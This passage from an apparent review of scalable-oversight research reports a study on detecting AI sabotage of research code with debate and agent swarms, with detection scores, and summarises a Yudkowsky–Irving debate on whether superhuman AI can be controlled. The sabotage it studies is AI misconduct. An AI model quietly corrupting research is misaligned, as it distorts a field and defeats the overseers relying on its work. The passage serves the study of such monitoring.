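Research is still a borderline case, because small errors can add up. Yudelson, Oza and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators*, point out that one sabotaged paper may do little damage, but repeated sabotage could gradually distort a whole field. When they used debate to look for such sabotage in research code, it brought little or no benefit. A swarm of agents that each investigated one specific kind of sabotage beat a lone judge by about 0.09 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing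 and 1 is perfect, but this difference was within the noise. The study tests the task on which the sketch depends, but it doesn't refute the sketch, because the work is in progress and didn't involve training the debaters.

The sketch concludes that nobody can yet make a strong safety argument of this kind, but suggests that better techniques could make one possible.

### Yudkowsky and Irving

Irving, who co-authored both the sketch and the original proposal, is now chief scientist of a new organisation called Resolution. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records his 90-minute debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. Yudkowsky is a long-standing critic of the idea that developers could control superhuman AI with methods like today's. They began by taking turns stating beliefs the other might reject, and each raised or lowered a hand to show how much he disagreed.

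Yudkowsky opened by claiming that superalignment, the problem of aligning superhuman systems, is "kind of beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors." Irving signalled strong disagreement. They then discussed how Resolution's work is supposed to reduce the danger, before discussing scalable oversight in depth.

Yudkowsky's claim and the safety case both concern institutions as well as mathematics. Even with a perfect protocol, a company would have to keep the system isolated, keep paying for debates after the product worked, and stop if the evidence about exploration was poor. The sketch answers only part of his claim, because it covers systems slightly beyond human ability and leaves much stronger ones for later.

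The training experiments can't show how well the method would work when the judge is much weaker than the system. In the DeepMind study, the judge could solve about 67% of the problems, and the proposer trained by debate could solve about 75%. A person supervising a superhuman system might be much further behind it.
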